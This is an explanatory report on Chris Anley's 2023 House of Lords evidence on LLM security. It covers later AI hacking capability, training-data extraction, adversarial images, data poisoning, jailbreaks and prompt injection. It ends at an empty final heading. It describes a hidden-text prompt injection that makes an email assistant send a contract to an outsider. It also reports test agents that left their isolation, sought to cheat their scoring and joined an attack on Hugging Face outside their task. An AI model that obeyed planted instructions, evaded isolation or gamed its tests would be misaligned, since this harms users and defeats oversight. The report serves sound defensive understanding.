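# Chris Anley's 2023 evidence to the House of Lords on the security of large language models

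## The inquiry, the witness and the hearing

On 19 September 2023 Chris Anley, chief scientist of the British security company NCC Group, gave evidence on large language models to a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Anley described what criminals were gaining from these models and how people can attack the models. ChatGPT had been public for less than ten months, and the committee was trying to work out what the government should do about large language models over the next three years.

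A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text by predicting it. Developers train one by collecting a very large body of text, often with programs that copy it from websites, and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well how a passage continues. To answer a prompt (the text a user types in), the model calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted in its final report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), that this design favours plausible text over accurate text, which partly explains why models make things up. The committee added that people cannot always trace how a given input led to a given output.

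### What the committee wanted to know

A select committee is a small cross-party group of members that a House of Parliament appoints to look into a subject. It can invite anyone to submit written evidence, question some of them in public, and publish a report with recommendations for the government to answer, but it cannot make law or give ministers orders. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law across Europe, said the government had two months to respond to this report. The response took three months, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the official record of the inquiry, which dates the report 2 February 2024 and the response 2 May.

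The Communications and Digital Committee had 13 members, with Baroness Stowell of Beeston in the chair, and a standing brief to consider "the media, digital and the creative industries". Cyber security is marginal to that brief, and this showed in the evidence. Of the 41 expert witnesses who appeared in person, Anley was the only one from a company whose main business is cyber security, while more than two dozen publishers, creators' bodies and licensing agencies sent in written evidence. Written submissions ran to more than 900 pages, and members also met smaller firms for round-table discussions and visited Google and UCL Business. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was its specialist adviser.

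The inquiry opened on 7 July 2023. According to UK Parliament's *Large language models* inquiry page, its remit was to examine what needed to happen over the next one to three years for the UK to respond to the opportunities and risks of LLMs. In its call for evidence, the committee asked how the models would develop and what the greatest opportunities and risks were. It also asked whether the White Paper, the government's March 2023 plan to regulate AI through existing regulators with central support, dealt with LLMs adequately, and whether those regulators had enough expertise and money. Finally, it asked what other options existed and how the British approach compared with those of the EU, the US and China. Before hearing any witnesses, the committee already expected the spread of these tools to make hacking, fraud and scams easier.

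In a statement that appeared in Computer Weekly's *Lords begin inquiry into large language models*, Stowell warned at the start against letting "the most scary of predictions" distract from the most pressing concerns, and equally against jumping to conclusions amid the hype. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, who put the first substantive question to Anley, asked about risks that were already emerging or could emerge within one to three years, a period that ended in September 2026. That short horizon fits Stowell's warning and gives a fair basis for checking Anley's answers later.

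### Anley and NCC Group

Anley has carried out thousands of penetration tests, code audits and design reviews since 1996, according to his NCC Group profile. A penetration test is an attack that a client commissions on its own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do.

Much of Anley's early published work is about databases. NCC Group's *Immortalising 20 years of epic research*, a catalogue of the company's papers, includes two that he wrote in 2002 on SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type SQL where a name or password should go, and the database will run it because nothing separates the visitor's text from the programmer's instructions. LLMs have a related problem, prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was given as data.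 This similarity makes a database specialist a reasonable choice of witness on language models.

Anley then co-wrote two books. *The Database Hacker's Handbook* (Wiley, 2005), written with Litchfield and other colleagues, explains how to break into and defend the seven most popular database servers. *The Shellcoder's Handbook*, written with Heasman and other colleagues and published in a second edition in 2007, covers why security holes appear in software generally, and how to find and close them. O'Reilly's *About the Authors* note for the first book credits Anley with white papers and security advisories on SQL Server, Sybase, MySQL, DB2 and Oracle. The note for the second lists Anley as a founder and director of NGSSoftware, a London security firm that NCC Group bought in November 2008. In its profile of Anley, the company also mentions research into AI and machine learning, which it calls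 "influential". At the hearing, Anley mentioned part of this research, on models that make security decisions, such as whether a face belongs to a given person.

Anley was still NCC Group's chief scientist in February 2026 and, according to NCC Group (2026), gave evidence to Parliament again that month, this time on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Anley told the committee that the bill as drafted covered only 0.1% of the UK private sector, and supported leaving regulation to each sector's regulators, a position Anley had also put to the Lords.

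NCC Group sells security testing. In evidence to a different parliamentary inquiry, it said it had more than 14,000 clients worldwide, including operators of critical infrastructure in energy, finance and communications. Its submission to the Lords called for compulsory third-party validation of LLM products, meaning testing by someone other than the maker, where the risk was high enough. No member of the committee raised at the hearing that NCC Group stood to gain contracts from such a requirement.

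The company's interest is a reason to examine that recommendation closely, but only a weak reason to dismiss it. Stuart Russell, an academic on the same panel, wanted a stricter rule that would require developers to show that a system meets safety requirements before they release it, as the builders of nuclear plants do. Anley also told the committee that the added risk from AI was "small to moderate", which ran against the company's interest, since a security firm has an incentive to exaggerate the danger.

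### The panel on 19 September

The Communications and Digital Committee split the afternoon into two panels, the first on opportunities and the second on risks. Anley sat on the second, which was the inquiry's third evidence session and began at 3.35 pm with nine members present. The committee's published transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), lists the panel's questions as Q21 to Q28.

Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Phil Blunsom was both a professor at Oxford and chief scientist at Cohere, which builds and sells LLMs. Lyric Jain founded and ran Logically, which uses AI and human specialists to identify disinformation for governments and social media platforms. Anley was therefore not the only witness with a commercial stake. Jain thought disinformation was the most pressing risk, and Blunsom thought the risks of LLMs were limited.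 Their commercial interests don't seem to fully explain these views, since Russell also put disinformation first, and Blunsom wanted heavy regulation wherever a model's output could decide something serious in a person's life.

Stowell opened by asking whether LLMs posed an existential risk or a limited one. Blunsom defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction and a limited risk as anything less, including crime, election interference and threats to national security. By that definition, he considered the risk from LLMs limited. He saw no strong existential risk that would call for a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change.

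Russell said he "would not completely disagree", at least about the models that existed then. He thought LLMs were not on the direct path to superintelligence (intelligence beyond the human kind), but they were "a piece of the puzzle", and working out where the piece fitted would be a very big step. The largest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, can look 60 to 80 moves ahead, for example, but for a robot that has to send a command to its motors every millisecond, the same number of steps covers less than a tenth of a second. People get round this by planning in layers, first deciding to attend a meeting and only later which foot to put forward. Russell said many research groups were working on the gap and making rapid progress. Some colleagues thought there might be as little as five years left to decide what to do. He was more conservative,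 but could not say with certainty that it would take more than 20.

Up to this point the two professors differed mainly over whether to classify a technology by what it can do now or by where research is taking it. Russell then made an argument that does not depend on AI being able to plan for the long term. Fairly simple learning algorithms that set prices in a competitive market learn to collude without communicating. AI systems in conversation with hundreds of millions of people might similarly shift opinion over time, making the public less worried about climate change, or making China and the West more hostile to each other until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. The collusion is a research finding, but the drift into war was speculation, and Russell presented it as something that might happen. If it is possible, a system that cannot make long-term plans could still pose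 an existential risk, and Blunsom would need to defend his classification. He never had to, because Stowell asked Russell a further question and then moved the panel on to specific risks.

Nobody asked Anley about any of this. Stowell had said at the outset that not every witness would answer every question, and she put this one to the two professors alone. Anley's silence is no evidence of a view in either direction. After the introductions Anley spoke only three times:

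- in Q24, on how attackers were using generative AI;
- in Q26, on security weaknesses in the models;
- in Q27, on what government and regulators should do.

In Q26, Baroness Healy of Primrose Hill asked about horizon scanning, the practice of watching for new threats. Anley answered in a sentence or two, then volunteered the material on the models' own weaknesses. That material made up half of the afternoon's security evidence. Anley did not speak in the closing exchange on whether the UK should have a national AI body, although Russell cited Anley's earlier remark about central convening in support of the idea.

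### Transcript, written evidence and press releases

Accounts of "NCC Group's evidence" can draw on several documents, of which the transcript is the authoritative record of what Anley told the committee. The committee also published separate written evidence from NCC Group as LLM0014, which was due by 5 September 2023, two weeks before the hearing. The witness list in the final report attributes LLM0014 to the company and marks Anley as having given both oral and written evidence. Repeated searches did not find the text of LLM0014, so the only guides to its contents are the company's summary and the committee's footnotes.

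That summary is a press release of 8 September, in which NCC Group (2023) set out the background to the inquiry and Anley commented on the main points of the submission. Anley named three areas of risk: bias, the use of models in cyber-attacks, and attacks on the models. The requests to policymakers went well beyond security. NCC Group wanted British datasets to be easier to use in training, so that models would reflect British languages, values and cultural references, and wanted people to be able to see where and how AI was in use. It also asked for mandatory validation, stronger regulators, regular reviews of the rules, more skills and a timetable for technical standards. At the hearing Anley called external validation important but did not say it should be compulsory, so the evidence that NCC Group wanted it to be compulsory comes from the company's summary of its written submission.

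A second release, NCC Group's *Security of large language models (LLMs)* (2023), came out on 21 September and covered the hearing. It is broadly faithful, but some of its quotations contain words that are not in the transcript, and two of the changes affect the meaning. In the release, Anley answers a question about what the government should do next by recommending that it promote third-party validation, transparency and benchmarking. In the transcript, those three things come up earlier, in Q26, as important where a model makes security decisions. When Baroness Featherstone asked about government action, Anley first recommended implementing the White Paper, and third-party tests came up as an example of what one regulator had proposed.

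The other change concerns a possible move from regulating AI as a product to regulating it as "an offensive capability", the way treaties and export rules treat dangerous technologies. In the release, Anley says that if the present approach falls short, the UK and its partners will have to ask "whether" to make that move. Anley told the committee that the question was "at what point" to make it, which comes closer to assuming the move will one day be necessary.

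NCC Group (2024) published a third release on 2 February 2024, the day of the committee's report. The company announced in the headline that the committee had adopted its recommendations on LLM security risks. This is the company's reading, which can be checked against the report.

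## What attackers gain from language models

In 2023, Chris Anley of NCC Group told the House of Lords that AI had raised cyber security risk by a "small to moderate" amount (Q24). The company was seeing "little to no direct evidence" of AI in the break-ins that clients had called it in to deal with. Its threat intelligence researchers, who follow attacks on other organisations, had anecdotal evidence that criminals were using generative AI for fraud and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or money). NCC Group had also researched how a language model could help an attacker, and found small gains in efficiency and capability.

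Harding also asked about the next three years, but Anley spoke only of risk "today", in "verifiable things we are seeing". He gave no figures and didn't explain how NCC Group had done its research, so readers can't directly check whether the gains were "small". In its February 2024 press release, NCC Group reported Anley as describing "moderate" but "noteworthy" gains in efficiency and capability, whereas the transcript has "small" for both.

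### What incident responders can see

An incident responder investigates an attack using what it left behind, such as log files, malicious programs and the emails that staff received. If an employee clicked a link in an email that a model had written, the responder can recover the email, trace the server that sent it and find out where the link led. But the wording doesn't prove that a model wrote the email, because a fluent criminal could have written the same words. The prompt is stored in an account with an AI company or on the attacker's own computer, and the responder can search neither. Phone calls usually leave even less evidence, because few people record them.

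NCC Group would therefore have seen little direct evidence of AI in attacks, whether attackers used it rarely or fairly often. To use invented numbers, if models wrote one in three phishing emails in 2023, and one in a hundred of those contained an unmistakable sign, such as a chatbot's own remarks pasted in by mistake, responders would find proof in one email out of 300. Anley's observation is some evidence against the idea that AI was already running whole attacks, because those would probably have looked unusual in the logs, but it is almost no evidence about whether people or models were writing the emails.

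Threat intelligence fills part of this gap. Its researchers may find a criminal selling an AI tool even if no victim could tell that anyone had used it. They can't tell from such cases how often attackers use these tools, so "anecdotal" was a fair description of their evidence.

### Emails, websites, voices and code

Anley's first example was phishing, in which a fake email persuades someone to open a link or a document. Criminals used to choose between sending one clumsy message to a million people and spending an hour on a convincing message to one. A model can write the convincing message quickly, and in good English whatever language the sender speaks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK government's technical authority on cyber security. Its January 2024 paper, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, said that generative AI could already produce lures without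 the translation, spelling and grammar mistakes that often give phishing away. For years, much of the advice employers gave their staff was to look for those mistakes.

The emails link to fake websites. The victim sees what looks like a familiar login page and types in a password, which goes to the attacker. Criminals could copy a real page long before 2023, so language models presumably helped mostly by making the work faster and any new text better.

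Voice cloning was probably the largest change from what had been possible before. It uses separate audio models rather than large language models, although a language model may write the script. Blunsom made this distinction at the hearing. He thought few people knew that a computer could perfectly replicate a voice, and gave banks that identify customers by voice as the obvious concern. Text seemed less new to him because people already distrust what they read more than what they see or hear. Anley's evidence covered generative AI as a whole, and somewhat less of it applies to language models than a quick reading suggests.

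The research finding concerned malicious programs and similar work. A gain in efficiency means doing a familiar job faster, as when a competent criminal has a model draft code he could have written himself. A gain in capability means doing something that was previously out of reach, which Anley described as "some small thing they could not previously do".

A small overall gain is plausible even if the model is very good at its part of the job. If writing emails and code takes up a fifth of an attacker's time, and a model halves it, the attacker saves only a tenth of the total. Getting into the network, staying unnoticed and collecting the money take as long as before. Jain, on the same panel, described a far larger gain in disinformation. He said a campaign that cost Russia's Internet Research Agency $10 million to $20 million in 2016 could now cost about $1,000, because 60% to 80% of the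 old budget went on creating and testing messages, which models can automate. That explains why the cost would fall, but not why it would fall so far, since removing even 80% of $10 million leaves $2 million. Still, producing text is most of the work in a disinformation campaign but not in a break-in, which is a good reason for the two witnesses' answers to differ so much.

### Why a small gain was worth watching

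Anley compared what attackers gain from language models with the "hugely increased" risks from ransomware and, to a lesser extent, supply-chain attacks. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. In a supply-chain attack, criminals break into a supplier to reach its customers. The NCSC has since called ransomware the most pervasive cyber threat to UK organisations, and cited the attack on Synnovis, an NHS supplier, which had a significant impact on citizens.

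The same percentage increase in losses does much more harm when a crime is already widespread than when it is rare. If AI increased losses by 10%, a crime that costs victims £10 million a year would cost them another £1 million, while one that costs £1 billion would cost them another £100 million. These figures are illustrative.

It's less clear that losses would rise in proportion to attackers' efficiency. A ransomware gang may be short of people who can negotiate with victims or launder the proceeds, in which case writing faster would help it little. But gains can also compound. If a gang sends 10% more emails and each is 10% more likely to work, it gets 21% more victims (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). In the £1 billion example, ordinary security could cancel the whole effect of AI by cutting the underlying losses by about 9%.

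The calculation leaves out people who could not carry out attacks before, because they caused no earlier losses for the 10% to apply to. If models let these people commit crimes, the losses would add to the existing total, and could be large even where the crime had been rare. Anley had grounds for treating this effect as minor in 2023, but most of the later evidence concerns it.

### Was Anley right about 2023?

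The NCSC's January 2024 assessment is the best check on Anley's answer, because it came out four months after the hearing and drew on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic sources. The NCSC judged that every type of attacker, skilled and unskilled, was already using AI to some degree. It also estimated how much AI would help attackers with each task over the following two years, on a scale that rises from minimal to moderate, then "uplift", then significant.

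| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states and organised crime | Novice criminals and hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching a target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
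| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's assessment agrees with Anley on most points. The NCSC expected AI to help most with deceiving people, and expected malware development to keep depending on human expertise. It thought AI could perhaps write malware that evades security filters, but only after training on good examples, which some highly capable states might have. It also shared Anley's concern about ransomware, warning on publication that AI would probably add to the global threat, since ransomware gangs often get in through phishing.

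Anley and the NCSC differ mainly over novices, for whom the NCSC forecast a significant improvement in phishing. Anley's "small" looks a little low for that group, though he was describing the present. Overall he was right about 2023, as far as anyone can tell. The finding on incident response was weak evidence, and Anley presented it as an absence of direct evidence that attackers were using AI, without claiming that they weren't.

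### Attacks that AI mostly carried out

By May 2025 the NCSC was putting more weight on AI's help in finding and exploiting software flaws, which it described in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* as the most significant development to expect. The time between a flaw's announcement and its use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It considered advanced attacks automated from start to finish "unlikely" before 2027, meaning a probability of roughly 25% to 35% on the scale British intelligence analysts use. It added that technical surprise was likely.

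In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a spying campaign that it had detected in mid-September, almost exactly two years after the hearing. Anthropic was highly confident that the group behind it worked for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude as an agent, a model that takes many steps towards a goal by itself, to target about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

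If those percentages measured human labour saved, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, far more than the small gain of 2023. But they probably overstate the saving, because Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, and people had to check its results. Anthropic was the only source for the estimate and published little technical detail that others could use to test it. However, because the attackers were working through Anthropic's own accounts, it could observe them in a way that NCC Group's responders never could. Without that access, investigators at one of the 30 targets might well have recorded an ordinary intrusion.

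The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, went further in that no person chose the target. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Some joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

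Because no criminal was involved, the case shows what AI agents can do but not how often criminals use them. A criminal also couldn't simply have bought the same agents, because the model that carried out most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR's account is limited too, because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Still, hundreds of agents organised an attack on a real company without human direction, about a year after the NCSC had called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely. The NCSC's forecast was about hostile states and criminals, so it hasn't strictly failed, but the technical obstacle behind it now looks much smaller.

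### What models could do by the end of 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability by the length of task a model can finish alone. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports its February estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that doubling took eight months. Two newer models then beat the faster trend. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimated that each would take an expert at least eight hours, and it had too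 few long tasks to find the model's limit.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to attack. The early ones had almost no defences and gave the model a foothold at the start. In May a version of Mythos Preview completed one range, a 32-step attack, in six of ten attempts, and another in three of ten. By then AISI had begun work on something harder.

That range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The builders followed standard defensive practice and did not plant a route for the model to find. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber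 test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out other limits. The network was smaller than most real ones, and no security team was watching it or responding. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. So the test showed that the models could work through a well-built network, but not whether they could get in from outside or avoid being caught. AISI nevertheless expects that the models can do more than the test required.

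Other testers also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 39% on hard challenges, up from Sol's 17%, and 63% on easy ones, up from 14%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws by itself. OpenAI gave the model its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", and said it now refuses 91.5% of attempts to talk it into cyber misuse, up from 59% for Sol. This is a real obstacle, but a patient attacker can keep trying.

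### Whether the assessment still holds

The models of December 2026 give attackers more than the small gains in efficiency and capability that Anley found. Finding an unplanned route through a hardened network goes well beyond "some small thing", and it typically costs only $168. The NCSC has also moved a long way from its 2024 forecasts. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the Zero Energy results, it said that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advises IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

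It is much harder to say how far the harm to victims has grown. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, cites the NCSC's 2025 review, which counted 429 incidents, 204 of them "nationally significant". In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the head of the NCSC puts incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the systems around it at more than 200 in the year to May 2026, about three-quarters of them probably linked to states. Neither figure separates out attacks that used AI, and any figure that did would be doubtful because responders still have trouble seeing whether attackers used it. "Small to moderate" probably understates the risk today, given what a skilled group can now delegate to a model, but the evidence for that comes mainly from tests and a few well-documented cases.

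Much of what attackers gain depends on how long the strongest models stay behind safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its protections, and its maker can't take it back. AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if the gap stays the same, an open model with similar abilities would appear between about March and June 2027.

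## Attacks on the models themselves

In Q26, Chris Anley described two weaknesses in AI models. A model trained on sensitive data can leak it, which Anley called one of the major risks in large language models. An attacker can also trick a model into returning a wrong answer, which matters most when the model makes a security decision, such as whether a face belongs to a given person. In the Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, Anley credits Blunsom with the second point, but Russell had described people tricking models, while Blunsom had talked about models that go wrong without being tricked. Baroness Healy then turned to AI in the health service, so Anley did not explain either weakness further.

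Anley did not use the term "prompt injection" at the hearing, and the only leaks he discussed were of training data, not of data belonging to a model's users. In its account of the hearing, NCC Group mentioned models leaking sensitive data but not that they had been trained on it.

Anley knew about prompt injection. Selvi (2022) explained it in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a December 2022 post on NCC Group's research blog, and thanked Anley for proofreading. *Safety, Security, Privacy & Prompts*, a 2023 NCC Group white paper, classes prompt injection as a new form of "adversarial perturbation", a category that also includes fooling an image classifier. Anley may therefore have omitted it because he meant his remark about tricking models to cover it, though the peers were unlikely to have known that. The written evidence doesn't settle the matter, because its text is missing and NCC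 Group's summary refers only to "the targeting of models by malicious cyber actors".

### How training data leaks

A model can predict most of its training text from general patterns such as grammar and common facts. A phone number follows no such pattern, so the model can predict its last digits from its first only by storing the number. The model is more likely to store a passage that appears many times, or to store passages in general if training continues until it fits its examples much better than new text, a fault called overfitting.

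Anley's 2022 paper *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* described two attacks that exploit this. In one, text extraction, the attacker obtains text he didn't already have by prompting a language model many times and ranking the outputs by how likely they are to be copies of its training data. A random-looking string is probably a copy if it is highly predictable to that model but not to similar ones.

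In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Finding someone's record in a hospital's training data, for example, may reveal that the person had a particular illness. The attacker first trains his own models on similar data. Because he knows which records went into those models, he can train another model to recognise how a system responds to records it was trained on, and then use it on the target system.

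Anley's team tried this attack on a model that predicted the length of hospital stays from invented patient records. They tested 16,000 records, half of them from the training set. Based on the published counts, the attack was correct for about 82% of the records, compared with 50% for guessing. The practical risk is lower than this accuracy suggests, because the attack wrongly flagged 17.5% of the records that were not in the training set. If only one in a hundred of the people an attacker checks was in the training set, about 21 of every 22 matches would be false. The signal is also usually weaker in a large language model, which is trained on most of its text only once or a few times.

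Text extraction has the stronger record against language models. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) recovered hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They included names and phone numbers, and some appeared in only one training document. Two months after the hearing, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) did the same to ChatGPT on a larger scale. Later work has concentrated on books. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous books almost completely, but even the largest models tested had not memorised most books. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude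 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, after bypassing its safety training.

Anley's warning has held up, although a novel that appears all over the internet is a poor guide to how often a model will reproduce a single private record. The surest and simplest defence in the 2022 paper is to leave sensitive data out of training. Developers can instead use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record affects the model much. Anley warned that its guarantees are extremely narrow and that it can be hard to implement.

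### What happens to users' data

Typing something into a chatbot does not by itself change the model. Russell told the committee that developers train these systems and then turn the learning off when they deploy them. But the company may keep the conversation and use it to train a later model, and Anley's warning about training data then applies to it. In an article published by the technology trade body techUK (2025), NCC Group advised users to assume that this happens unless the provider assures them otherwise.

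User data can also leak even if no model was trained on it. NCC Group's 2023 white paper mentions security incidents that exposed other users' chat histories, which could happen to any online service. It also counts the extraction of data "sent as inputs to the production model" as a data breach. Such extraction has become much more serious as companies have connected models to mailboxes, files and payment systems, because the input may now include most of what a person has stored.

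### Inputs that change a classifier's answer

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of a set of categories. It is trained to score realistic pictures correctly, but the vast majority of possible pixel combinations are not realistic pictures, and its scores for those can be almost anything. An attacker alters a picture to find a combination that still looks like the original to a person but gets the score the attacker wants.

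Anley's method for finding an image that fools a classifier is very simple. A program adds random noise to 5% of the pixels and checks the classifier's score for the category the attacker has chosen. If the score has gone up, the program keeps the altered picture and repeats the process from there. After four failures it halves the amount of noise. In about three minutes, this changed the classifier's label for a photograph from Bernese mountain dog, with 73% confidence, to golf cart, with 99%, though the altered picture was visibly noisy. A more careful version, which made the smallest useful change to each pixel, changed another picture's label from hamster to burrito with much less damage to the image.

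The attacker in this example does not see inside the model but needs its scores. A service that returns only "yes" or "no" and limits how often anyone can query it makes the search much harder. Developers can also train a model to withstand altered pictures, though Anley noted reports that this reduces accuracy and may leave the model more exposed to other attacks.

The paper's face-recognition experiment used a different weakness, data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data. Anley trained a basic system to admit Anley and refuse everyone else, then added pictures of various people in flat tweed caps to the "access granted" examples and trained it again. The retrained system still recognised Anley but also let in almost anyone wearing a flat cap. The experiment has little to do with language models, but it shows well why face recognition needs outside testing, since a tester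 who tried only bare-headed strangers would have passed the system.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Language models also have adversarial inputs, and Russell had described two examples in Q24. His research group and others had found that putting a particular unintelligible string before a question was very effective at bypassing a model's safety training. They had also altered a picture of the Eiffel Tower, in a way people could not see, so that a model shown it would answer any question, including those its makers had trained it to refuse.

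Both are jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety training and give an answer its maker has forbidden. In prompt injection, an attacker tries to make the model follow his instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. The attacker may be the app's own user, as in Selvi's 2022 examples, in which people on Twitter made a bot that promoted remote working post whatever they liked. Indirect prompt injection is more dangerous. The attacker has no access to the system, but he harms its user by planting instructions in something the system will later read, such as a web page, a CV or an email.

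Older documents often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, an NCSC post by Martin R published three weeks before the hearing, defined prompt injection as a user creating an input "designed to make the model behave in an unintended way", which would include most jailbreaks. The difference matters for defence. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but an instruction to forward a document isn't harmful in itself. Whether it is an attack depends on who gave it, and an assistant that refused every such instruction would be useless.

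### An email assistant that gives away its user's mail

Suppose someone connects an AI assistant to a work mailbox and asks it every morning to summarise the new messages. The assistant can search the whole mailbox, read mail from strangers, and send mail without the user's approval. A stranger sends a message that includes a paragraph in white text on a white background. The user can't see the paragraph, but the software extracts it with the rest of the message. The paragraph is an instruction to find the latest contract in the mailbox and send it to an outside address.

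The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the new messages into one sequence of text and passes it to the model. The model predicts what should come next, which is usually a summary. But the model has also learned in training that a request is normally followed by an attempt to carry it out, so the most likely continuation may be commands to search for the contract and then send it. The software runs both commands because they are correctly formatted and the user has authorised the assistant to search and send. The user gets a summary that may look normal.

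The theft needs all three permissions. If the assistant can't see old mail, it has no contract to send. If it reads only messages from colleagues, the stranger's paragraph never reaches the model, although an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account could still get in. If it can't send anything without the user's approval, it can't email the contract to the attacker, but the developer must also block other ways of sending data out. For example, an assistant that can open web links could put the stolen text into the address of a page on the attacker's server.

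In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC post of December 2025, David C recommends a general rule for setting these limits: when a model processes text from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". The rule came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, an assistant reading a stranger's message shouldn't be able to search the user's mailbox, because the stranger can't. Brauchler, a technical director at NCC Group, similarly recommends a "gatekeeper" that stops a model from having untrusted data and trusted functions at the same time.

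The rule makes the assistant less useful, since strictly applied it would stop the assistant from reading a customer's email and then looking up the order it mentions. A developer can recover some of that usefulness by having one model with no permissions read the email and enter details such as the order number in a fixed form, and having a second model act only on the form. An attacker can still get a false order number into the form, but can no longer give the second model a new task.

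### Why the SQL remedy doesn't carry over

Like SQL injection, prompt injection begins when a program joins instructions and data into one string. SQL injection has a reliable remedy, the parameterised query. The program first sends the database a command with gaps in it, and the database interprets the command. The program then supplies the visitor's text as values for the gaps. Because the command's meaning is already fixed, the database treats even a valid SQL command in the name field as a name.

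Selvi had pointed out in 2022 that language models have no equivalent. The NCSC also knew this in 2023. Martin R's post said there were no failsafe measures against prompt injection, and suggested putting fixed rules on top of the model to prevent damaging actions. TechFinitive's *AI chatbots a security risk due to LLMs* reported an early NCSC warning, also from David C, that a model can't inherently distinguish an instruction from the data supplied with it. All of this was publicly available to a committee that wanted to ask Anley about prompt injection.

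David C's post of December 2025 explains why the problem may never go away. A database treats instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. Inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". The model uses everything in the prompt to predict the next token, which is a word or word fragment. Developers can mark some of the text as data, train the model to give priority to real instructions, or try to detect attacks. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out, because the underlying technology doesn't distinguish instructions from data. Lists of banned phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can reword a message in endless ways.

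David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a classic confused-deputy attack, someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for him, as the stranger did with the email assistant. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that they should expect a language model to be confused sometimes and limit what it can do when that happens. They should also log its actions, since attackers often need several tries and the failed ones may be noticed before one succeeds. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without defending them. It took a decade of breaches to improve matters.

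This argument, based on how models work, convincingly shows that training a model cannot guarantee that every attack will fail, but the share of attacks that succeed could still be very small.

### How often the attacks work in 2026

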